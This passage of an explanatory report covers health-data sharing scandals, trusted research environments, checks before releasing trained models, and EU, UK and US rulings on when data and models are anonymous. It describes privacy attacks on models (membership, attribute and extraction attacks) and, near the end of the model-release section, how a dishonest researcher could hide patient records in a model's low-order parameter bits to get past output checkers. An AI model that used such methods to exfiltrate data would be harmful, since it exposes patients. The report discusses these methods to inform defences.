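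*UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (Digital Health, 2026) reported that the government approved the use of participants' GP records in February 2026. NHS England had already insisted that these records stay off the platform until UK Biobank had output checking, so they were not there for the sellers to take.

### Permission and copies

None of these five cases involved broken encryption or an attack on a model. The NHS bodies and the Royal Free acted without the agreement of patients or GPs, while UK Biobank had its volunteers' consent but later lost control of the data. For two of the three listings, the hospitals say that someone borrowed a password.

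Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the UK Biobank case that supervision has to continue after a researcher gains access, with institutions answerable for where the data go next. This is sound, although UK Biobank did have annual reports and contractual powers to audit, but no barrier that worked when a researcher ignored the contract. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the move to the platform because it deals with a weakness "built on trust". However, the platform alone was not enough, since UK Biobank believes the sellers took the data from it.

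Nobody can reliably recall health data once they have been shared. UK Biobank can ask an institution to delete its copy, but it usually has only the institution's word that this has been done. A participant who withdraws can stop UK Biobank from using her data in future, but withdrawal does not by itself erase copies that others already hold. Likewise, a hospital that discovered memorised records in a published model would have no way to retrieve every downloaded copy.

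It is harder to show that describing the data as anonymous reduced trust in the schemes. The description does not always match the facts. The British Heart Foundation's chief scientist called Foresight's data "anonymous", while medConfidential says that they are personal data and that the developers and the ICO agree. People who later learn that a record can be traced have some reason to feel misled. But the clearest evidence of anger points to other causes. In 2021 patients had little notice, and UK Biobank's committee found that participants' biggest complaint was hearing the news from the media first. Few participants withdrew, though some may have stayed because they valued the research rather than because they were reassured.

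### Limits of the case histories

None of these schemes failed because a trained model revealed a patient's record, but this is weak evidence that models are safe. Two of the schemes never collected their data, and Streams did not learn from patient data. Very few people can use the system that holds Foresight, so outsiders have had no chance to attack it. Researchers have trained many models on UK Biobank data, including Delphi-2M, so the absence of known leaks there is slightly stronger evidence. Still, an attacker who extracted a record from a downloaded model would leave no trace, as would someone who searched a downloaded file.

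The committee thinks there is a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and it wants this reviewed urgently. It gives no example of anyone having done so. Its concern is reasonable because a trained model is the sort of result researchers might expect to export from the platform.

The five cases are also a selective sample, since all are British and are remembered because they caused a scandal. Many other hospitals and cohorts have shared records without one, so the cases do not show how often sharing goes wrong, and they may make some causes look more common than they are. A journalist can discover a missing permission from letters and contracts, or a sale from a public listing, but a colleague who looks up one person's diagnosis leaves no such documents.

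## Trusted research environments and the release of trained models

The platform that UK Biobank closed in April 2026 is a trusted research environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. The NHS calls its own versions secure data environments. Staff normally inspect whatever a researcher wants to take out, a step that UK Biobank's platform lacked. They can inspect a table or a graph well, but a trained model is much harder to inspect because it may consist of millions of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

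### From application to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people with diabetes return to hospital after a hip operation. If she applies to NHS England's national environment, staff vet her, her purpose and the legal position before anyone signs a data sharing agreement, according to its *Transparency Notice*. She then logs in to a remote desktop with statistical software and pseudonymised records, limited to what her question needs. The usual restrictions stop her from reaching the internet or copying and pasting out of the system, according to *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) from DARE UK, a publicly funded programme for research on sensitive data.

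British data holders usually describe these controls with the Five Safes, a scheme devised by Felix Ritchie of the University of the West of England.

| | What the environment's staff do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Train and approve each researcher, who signs a declaration | Someone borrows a login, as two hospitals said of the UK Biobank sales |
| Safe projects | Check that the data owner has approved the purpose | The purpose drifts, as GPs complained about Foresight |
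| Safe data | Remove direct identifiers and unneeded fields | A few dates may still single out a patient |
| Safe settings | Block downloads and monitor the work | A researcher can remember or photograph the screen |
| Safe outputs | Check every file before it leaves | The checker misses something |

Ball's *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (2025) describes the last step for the NHS environment in North East England and North Cumbria. The researcher fills in a form explaining which data and methods produced the result, and a reviewer approves the result, rejects it or sends it back. Two reviewers independently check results from the most sensitive data. Researchers must remove every count under 10 and submit even a single number they could easily memorise.

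Removing small counts does not always protect a patient. Suppose one table shows that 12 people in Joan Pettifer's district have hepatitis C, and a later table that leaves out people born in 1951 shows 11. Both counts are large enough to release, but subtracting one from the other reveals that one person in the district born in 1951 has the disease. Reviewers in the North East therefore compare each request with earlier releases.

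### OpenSAFELY and the Goldacre Review

In most environments the researcher can see individual patients' records. OpenSAFELY, which a team at Oxford's Bennett Institute built to study GP records during the pandemic, removes that access. Bennett Institute (2025) describes how it works:

1. The researcher writes code on her own computer and tests it on randomly generated dummy patients.
2. She publishes the code and submits it.
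3. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records, inside the data centres of the companies that already store them for GPs. A public web page logs every job.
4. She sees only summary results, in a secure viewing area.
5. At least two trained people check anything she wants to take out.

The institute chose this design because it does not consider pseudonymisation secure enough, even inside a locked system. The design would have made the UK Biobank sales much harder, since the sellers would never have had participants' records on their screens. But researchers also cannot browse the real data for oddities that the dummy patients lack, which is a drawback.

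Ben Goldacre, who leads the institute, also led a review for the government, published in April 2022, which recommended that researchers work in a small number of trusted research environments instead of receiving pseudonymised copies of the data. In *This open source project is using Python, SQL and Docker*, he describes OpenSAFELY as a move from trusting approved researchers to having proof of what they do. Later in 2022, in *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data*, the UK health department committed to making secure data environments the default way to use NHS data for research.

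The UK government cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 86% of respondents were more comfortable with access through trusted research environments than with data sharing. This comparison does not show what people would think of a model that leaves the environment after training on their records.

### Models that contain the records

DARE UK's recommendations came from the GRAIMATTER project, whose team interviewed staff at 20 trusted research environments, 14 of them British. None had a mature process for checking trained models. The team's tests also showed that a person cannot tell whether a model is safe by looking at it.

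Some trained models contain patient records, so an outsider who has the model file needs no attack to get them. A nearest-neighbour model diagnoses a new patient by finding, say, the five most similar patients in its training data and taking their most common diagnosis, so its file must contain every training record. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who survived and patients who died. If the boundary is curved, the model keeps the records of borderline and misclassified patients, which fix the boundary's position. If it is straight, a developer can reduce the model to one weight per variable and delete the records. Gaussian process models also need the original records. DARE UK advises environments not to release any of these models in their standard form.

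An ordinary regression can cause the same problem by accident. The standard function for fitting one in the programming language R saves the training data inside the model file by default, so a researcher who thinks she is exporting five coefficients may also be exporting data on every patient. Decision trees carry a smaller risk. A tree sorts patients into groups called leaves, and some popular software allows a leaf to hold a single patient, much like a table cell with a count of one. A checker could find such leaves in one tree, but not realistically in a forest of hundreds of trees.

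Whether a neural network has memorised any patients depends on the data and the training. Its file contains no list of patients to check, so the trusted research environment's staff have to test the model.

### Tests before release

DARE UK recommends that staff set some patients aside at the start and never give their records to the researcher. These serve as held-out patients when she asks to export her model. Staff then take the following steps:

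1. They read the training code, insist on a file format they can open, and check that the file is far smaller than the training data.
2. They run the model on the held-out patients. If it does much worse than the researcher reported, it has probably overfitted.
3. They run membership and attribute attacks, and look at the most exposed patients as well as the average.
4. They compare the results with limits agreed in advance.

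The data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the records, agrees those limits when it approves the project. The environment's staff then apply them.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents free software, SACRO-ML, that automates much of this. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings, such as those that allow a decision tree leaf to hold only one patient. Staff keep the limits on these settings in a file that researchers cannot edit. After training, the software runs the likelihood-ratio attack and a worst-case membership attack. The worst-case attack learns from the model's real training and held-out patients, so it needs no shadow models.

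For attribute inference, the software blanks out one fact about a patient, tries every possible value and notes which makes the model most confident. It guesses only if one value stands out. The score is

risk ratio = share of training patients guessed correctly / share of held-out patients guessed correctly.

In the first section's invented example, 300 correct guesses among training patients and 295 among held-out patients would give a ratio of 1.02, and 300 against 100 would give 3. Smith and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as a leak, but chance alone could produce 1.02, so staff need to allow some margin above 1.

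GRAIMATTER did not cover medical images or models pretrained on outside data, which now include most medical language models. The SACRO-ML attacks that Smith and colleagues describe test for membership and attribute inference, but would not prompt a model to continue a patient's notes. The worst-case attack assumes the worst about what an attacker knows, but someone could still invent a better attack.

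A model can also pass because the test is weak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training patients, it would flag one on average even if the model leaked nothing. Chance would produce three or more flags about 8% of the time, so a checker who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm would need four to conclude that the model leaks. If the model had completely exposed two patients, the checker would see four or more flags only about a quarter of the time. Knolle and colleagues found this kind of uneven exposure in diagnostic models, where a few patients were highly exposed and the rest hardly at all.

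Brännvall and colleagues recommend that testers first try their methods on models with a known leak and report the smallest leak each method can detect. They also want the people who run the test to be independent of those who decide on release.

### What environments allow in 2026

England has 11 regional secure data environments besides the national one, and their rules on models vary widely. The table also includes UK LLC, a research environment that holds data from long-running British cohort studies.

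| Environment | Can researchers take trained models out? | Date of rule |
|---|---|---|
| North East and North Cumbria | No, unless its access committee approves an exception | February 2025 |
| Eastern England | Yes, if output checkers are satisfied with the SACRO-ML results | March 2026 |
| South West | Procedures not yet written | May 2026 |
| UK LLC | No | May 2026 |

The Eastern England rule comes from the regional secure data environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026). The environment's output checkers can release a model, ask for changes or refuse to release it. The South West's secure data environment had no live projects when BNSSG ICB, an NHS board in the region, answered a freedom of information request (*Secure Data Environment (SDE) Policies and/or Procedures*, 2026).

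UK LLC has become stricter about moving models. In December 2025 researchers could ask to bring an existing model into its environment, according to UK LLC (2025), but by May 2026 they could not move models in or out. UK LLC (2026) expects to relax the rule on bringing models in as people understand the risks better.

Brännvall and colleagues report that Finland's health data authority asks applicants to complete a questionnaire on how they built a model, and one of its many questions is about attack testing. The European Health Data Space, a new EU law, requires an official body to review each download so that only non-personal data leaves the research environment.

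*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common British framework of 28 recommendations, each assigned to someone such as the researcher or the environment's operator. The framework sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. This is a sensible way to allocate limited checking time, provided nobody assumes that a small model is safe, since even a tiny nearest-neighbour model trained on 200 patients stores the records of all 200.

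### Three ways to give access

Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* says researchers want to take a model out of a trusted research environment to publish it so that others can check the work, to train it further on other data, and to use it in clinics. The platform's team advises keeping such exports to a minimum. The alternatives are to let outsiders send queries to the model, or to confine all use to the environment.

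| | Release the parameters | Serve predictions | Use only inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attack the model | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with an account | Approved researchers |
| What they could do | Inspect it and query it without limit | Query it within set limits | Query it on a monitored system |
| Can the holder withdraw it? | No | Yes, but not past answers | Yes |
| Can hospitals use it for care? | Yes | Yes | Not directly |

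Releasing a model's parameters is best for science but hardest to undo. If somebody publishes a stronger attack in 2030, it will work on every copy released in 2026. Holders can allow for this by testing against a stronger attacker than they expect, as Brännvall and colleagues suggest, but that margin may not cover a new type of attack. Differential privacy also covers new types of attack, but it reduces accuracy.

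A holder who serves a model's predictions can check who is asking, limit the number of queries and shut the service down. Black-box queries are enough for membership inference, so DARE UK is too optimistic in considering that such controls, applied robustly, give users only anonymous results. Knolle and colleagues queried each public X-ray model only once per image, so a limit of a hundred queries a day would hardly have slowed an attacker interested in one person. The query would not look suspicious either, because a doctor seeking a diagnosis also submits one patient's X-ray.

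The service could return only a diagnosis and hide the model's confidence. This helps, but Brännvall and colleagues note that attacks can still succeed with labels alone, and that an attacker can get round query limits by opening many accounts. Some holders put the model inside a medical device or a program instead of a web service. DARE UK warns that people can hack such software fairly easily.

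If the model stays inside the trusted research environment, as Foresight has, only approved researchers can attack it, and those who trained it could already see the records. The main drawback is for patients, because doctors cannot use the model's forecasts to prevent heart attacks, for example. Outside researchers also have to rely on the developers' account of how well the model works, unless they get access to the environment to check.

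### Why federated learning does not protect the finished model

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to each participating hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends back the updated parameters. The server then averages them and starts another round.

This avoids creating one large store of records that someone could steal or sell, but it does not stop the model from memorising patients. In the simplest version, each hospital sends back the average gradient for its share of every batch, and the server averages these, weighted by the number of patients. The result is exactly the gradient the server would have calculated from the pooled records, so the finished model is the same and retains as much about Joan. Other versions do more training between rounds and give a slightly different model, but Joan's record still shapes its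 parameters.

Federated learning also creates new ways for training data to leak. Brännvall and colleagues point out that every exchange of parameters during training is itself a release, and Ziller's team showed that a dishonest server could reconstruct training images from these exchanges. DARE UK recommends testing the finished federated model like any other model.

OpenSAFELY also sends code to two data centres, but this problem does not arise when the code produces tables. According to Bennett Institute (2025), the analyst combines the results from the two centres, and output checkers can read the tables. Checkers could not read a neural network's parameters in the same way.

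### Cost, delay and dishonest insiders

Checking every file by hand is expensive, and UK Biobank estimated that it would take 80 staff. Most files need little attention, however. DARE UK cites a rule of thumb that software can approve about 90% of ordinary outputs, while 9% need a quick human check and 1% need an expert. Models need expert review more often. DARE UK's *VISTA* project, which helped Eastern England to adopt the SACRO tools and export machine learning results, cost £393,725 over 14 months. Environments that adopt the same procedures later should pay less.

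Researchers also complain of delay. The North East aims to review standard requests within five working days and allows each project five requests a week. This is tolerable for a paper, but a developer whose model fails review has to retrain it and submit it again. Automatic warnings before training should prevent some of these failures. *SACRO* (Oldfield and Green, 2024) describes similar software for tables and graphs, which gives researchers immediate feedback and shows checkers a traffic-light rating.

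Small teams have the strongest complaint, because they can least afford to release a model. DARE UK advises environments to charge researchers for attack tests, and says researchers should budget for any secure web service. A large company can absorb those costs, but a hospital team with one grant may give up on releasing its model. Environments do save small teams from building their own secure systems, and OpenSAFELY pairs newcomers with experienced users. DARE UK also suggests that environments share a pool of experts. None of this covers the charges for release, so funders will probably have to cover them if they want models from small teams.

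GRAIMATTER's literature search found no data breach from a trained model, but the search dates from 2022, when few health models were in use, so the result doesn't show that the precautions are excessive.

Dishonest insiders are the hardest problem, because a researcher can deliberately hide records in a model. The timeline model that Stibbe and colleagues trained has 49.5 million parameters of 32 bits each. A researcher could store 396 million bits of patient data in a model of that size by overwriting the last 8 bits of each parameter. This would change each parameter's value by less than 0.01% and barely affect the predictions. Joan's year of birth, sex, state and four diagnoses take about 73 bits, so the file could carry the same kinds of details for more than five million patients without getting larger.

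Testing for memorisation would not find patient records that a researcher has deliberately hidden in a model. SACRO-ML can save a copy of the model when training ends and compare it with the one the researcher submits, which would expose a later change. Staff could also round off the last digits of every parameter, or train the final model themselves from code they have read. A determined insider may find another way to hide records, but these steps would stop a researcher from simply exporting a file of patient records labelled as a model.

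## Rulings on whether data and models are anonymous

A developer who wants to take a model out of a trusted research environment has a strong legal reason to call it anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it cover only personal data. Someone who holds anonymous data can publish them, sell them or keep them indefinitely, and the patients the data came from have no right to object.

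### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR, data are personal if they relate to someone whom the holder or another person could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EU's Court of Justice disregards a method if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, because the method is impossible, is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The regulation sets no numerical limit for this likelihood, whereas the European Medicines Agency sets one for released records.

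The most detailed account of the test for anonymity is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national regulators. Under the draft, an attacker can identify a patient without learning her name, by distinguishing her from others in a way that would let someone treat her differently. The data holder has to consider everyone who might get the data, including neighbours, colleagues and criminals, and should not assume that they lack a motive.

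A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, though it can support technical measures. Illegal methods of re-identification must still be considered if there is evidence that people ignore the law. The board has no authority over UK Biobank, but on this reading, UK Biobank's contracts with researchers would do little to show that its data is anonymous after the sales on Xianyu.

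### The same record in different hands

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, received comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors while deciding whether to compensate them. The SRB replaced their names with random codes and kept the only key, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) reports that the SRB then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

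A lower court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice overturned the annulment on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025)). The Court made three points, summarised in Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data are not always personal for a recipient who lacks the key. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB had to name Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

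The table applies the judgment and the board's draft guidelines to Joan Pettifer's record, with her name replaced by a code. The last column assumes the record also meets Safe Harbor, HIPAA's list of details to remove.

| Who has the record | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, which keeps the key | Personal data | De-identified |
| A company analysing it on the hospital's instructions | Personal data | De-identified |
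| A university doing its own research, with no means of identifying her | Anonymous for the university | De-identified |
| The public, after the university puts it online | Personal data if someone likely to see it could identify her | De-identified |

According to the EDPB, the record becomes personal data for the university too if the university is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who could identify Joan.

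### The IQVIA fine

IQVIA analyses health data for drug companies and researchers. The Italian data protection regulator, the Garante, fined its Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database of about a million patients of 800 family doctors, which IQVIA said was anonymous (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026). *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) describes how IQVIA had commissioned an add-on that copied records from the doctors' software. The doctors received the software free in return.

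Each patient kept the same code for years, which linked their diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and vaccinations. The database also held year of birth, sex and location. The regulator found that this combination made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means, according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*.

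Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, sets out three of IQVIA's arguments and the regulator's answers:

1. IQVIA argued that the codes were meaningless strings. The regulator replied that hashing an identifier makes it unreadable but leaves the record just as unique.
2. An assessment based on k-anonymity had given a risk value of 3, which IQVIA called low. The regulator replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the details in a record, so a patient might still stand out by the rest.
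3. IQVIA relied on *EDPS v SRB*, as a recipient that could not identify anyone. The regulator replied that IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid for it and owned the database, which made it responsible from the moment the records left the surgery.

The second answer is sound because nobody can know which of a patient's dozens of dated events a neighbour remembers. IQVIA's position was also weak because doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields that the add-on did not filter. The database therefore contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300.

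IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). In May, the French regulator had fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million over two health data warehouses, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). It also rejected the argument that the data were anonymous, according to GRC Report's *France's Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA's Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*.

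IQVIA used the Italian database for statistical studies, and the ruling did not concern a trained model. But a patient-timeline model also needs each patient's events linked in order. By the Italian regulator's reasoning, a developer who collects such records is handling personal data and needs a legal basis for the training, even if the finished model is anonymous.

### When a model counts as anonymous

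In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous, because training data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters and someone may be able to extract that data.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody will extract personal data about them directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. The assessment depends on who can access the model, so regulators may expect less testing of one that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download. The test would be easier for Foresight, which has stayed inside the NHS environment, than for the public chest X-ray models that Knolle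 and colleagues attacked.

The developer has to produce the evidence. The board wants regulators to look for:

- the risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice and the attackers the developer had in mind;
- the measures taken at each stage, such as removing unneeded personal data or training with differential privacy;
- the ratio of training data to parameters and its effect on the model;
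- reports of attack tests, with who ran them, when, how and with what results;
- what the developer told the organisations that use the model about the remaining risks.

Tests of whether a model is anonymous should cover membership and attribute inference, and attempts to make the model repeat or reconstruct its training data. Passing them is evidence that the model resists those attacks, but not others. If the developer's documents do not show that its anonymisation measures worked, a regulator can find the developer in breach of the GDPR for that alone.

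A developer gains a lot if a regulator accepts that a model is anonymous, because the GDPR then does not apply to the model's later use. The board also considers that unlawful training should not affect that use. If the model still contains personal data, a hospital that uses somebody else's model should check that the training was lawful. The opinion does not analyse the stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records, so it is an incomplete guide for hospitals.

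### Hamburg's argument

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had reached a different conclusion in July 2024, in a discussion paper on language models and personal data. A language model splits text into tokens, and training keeps only numbers that describe how tokens relate to each other. "Pettifer" might become three tokens, none of which identifies anyone. On this view, the model stores no personal data, even if it sometimes outputs them. Joan could ask a chatbot's operator to correct or delete an output about her, but she would have no claim over the model itself.

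Hamburg's argument from tokens is weak. A compressed file of Joan's notes also consists of numbers with no readable name, but it isn't anonymous, because software can restore the text. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Li and colleagues' results also count against Hamburg's argument, because medical training made a model much more likely to repeat passages from patients' notes.

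The Hamburg commissioner's argument about effort was better. Extraction attacks can be laborious or illegal, so the commissioner doubted that they are means reasonably likely to be used. This may often be right for a model trained on de-identified notes, because the successful attacks began with text from the notes themselves. It was wrong for the model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on notes with names, which disclosed diagnoses when given the details on an appointment reminder. Anonymity therefore depends on the model and the attacker, which supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach.

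### Trained models under HIPAA

In the United States, a record is de-identified under HIPAA if it meets Safe Harbor, which lists the identifiers to remove, or if an expert judges it to be de-identified, regardless of who holds it. The privacy rule does not mention trained models. HIPAA no longer covers records that meet Safe Harbor, so it does not require a hospital that trains a model on them to test the model for memorisation.

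The position is less clear when a hospital trains on identifiable notes, as Li and colleagues did with the Yale records. The Safe Harbor list is of little use for a file of parameters, which has no name or date fields to remove. An expert could certify that the risk of identifying patients from the model is very small, but the rule does not explain how to measure that risk. When proposing changes to its separate security rule in January 2025, HHS wrote that patient information in training data and prediction models remains protected while a hospital holds it, but this does not settle when a model contains such information.

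Since 2025, California's consumer privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. But the law exempts patient information covered by HIPAA, so it has little effect on hospital models.

In the EU, a developer who has not tested a model lacks the evidence to call it anonymous. Under Safe Harbor, however, a hospital has little legal incentive to check whether anyone could be identified from its records, because it loses protection for them if it actually knows that someone could be.

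### Pending changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person. It would not become personal data for that organisation just because a later recipient could identify them. The first rule resembles *EDPS v SRB*, but the second contradicts the board's draft guidelines. A developer who could not identify anyone from a model might then publish it as anonymous, even if a downloader with more knowledge could recover a patient's record.

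In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. During the consultation on the draft guidelines, which ran until 30 October, the law firm SKW Schwarz wrote that the negotiations were still under way, but it left open whether they still covered the definition.

The European Health Data Space Regulation took effect in March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing records for research apply only from March 2029. Researchers will be able to apply for access to records to train algorithms, but they must work in a secure environment and may not try to re-identify anyone. They may take out only non-personal data, so they will be able to take out a trained model only if it is anonymous.

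### Attack scores and the legal standard

An average attack score cannot show that a model meets the EDPB's standard, because the risk must be insignificant for each person. A model whose average score is close to guessing could still leave one patient in a hundred highly exposed, which is 100 people in a training set of 10,000. The board's draft guidelines treat a whole dataset as personal data if anonymisation fails for some of the people in it and the holder does not separate their records. The holder of a finished model can't remove those 100 patients without retraining it.

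Under the guidelines, an attack that works on a single person can be enough to defeat anonymity, but only if the attacker has good reason to trust the result. In the board's example, someone infers salaries from company data and gets one right but can't tell which one, so the attack does not count. The same reasoning would support treating the timeline model that Stibbe and colleagues tested with random markers as anonymous, because the model's confidence gave an attacker little reason to trust any one guess. It would not support treating the diagnostic models in Knolle's audit as anonymous, because an attacker with reference models can tell that an unusual patient's result is reliable.

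The board also has a test for telling a leak from ordinary prediction, and it closely matches Feldman's definition of memorisation. The holder produces the data with and without a person's record and checks whether the inference works both times. But training is partly random, so one pair of models could differ by chance. A reliable test would need many models, as in Knolle's audit, and few hospitals could train that many large models.

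It is harder to determine by experiment which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. Attackers rarely lack the computing power, but they may also need the patient's own X-ray. In another of the board's examples, a research institute with strong security can disregard patients' friends and relatives because a leaked table is unlikely to reach them. A developer who publishes a model cannot assume this, since a former partner with an old discharge summary can download it.

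Regulators would also have to decide whether learning that someone was in the training data matters. The board accepts that membership can reveal personal information, but the inference must be liable to affect the person's rights or interests. Membership of a cancer treatment dataset clearly meets that test, but membership of a general emergency department's dataset may not.

Differential privacy fits the legal wording better than attack scores do, because it limits the risk to every patient, provided the developer sets the limit per patient. But neither the GDPR nor the EDPB specifies which epsilon makes a risk insignificant.

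A model judged anonymous can also lose that status later. Under the board's draft guidelines, anonymous data becomes personal again once better techniques make the likelihood of identification more than insignificant. Every hospital with a copy of the model would then hold personal data.
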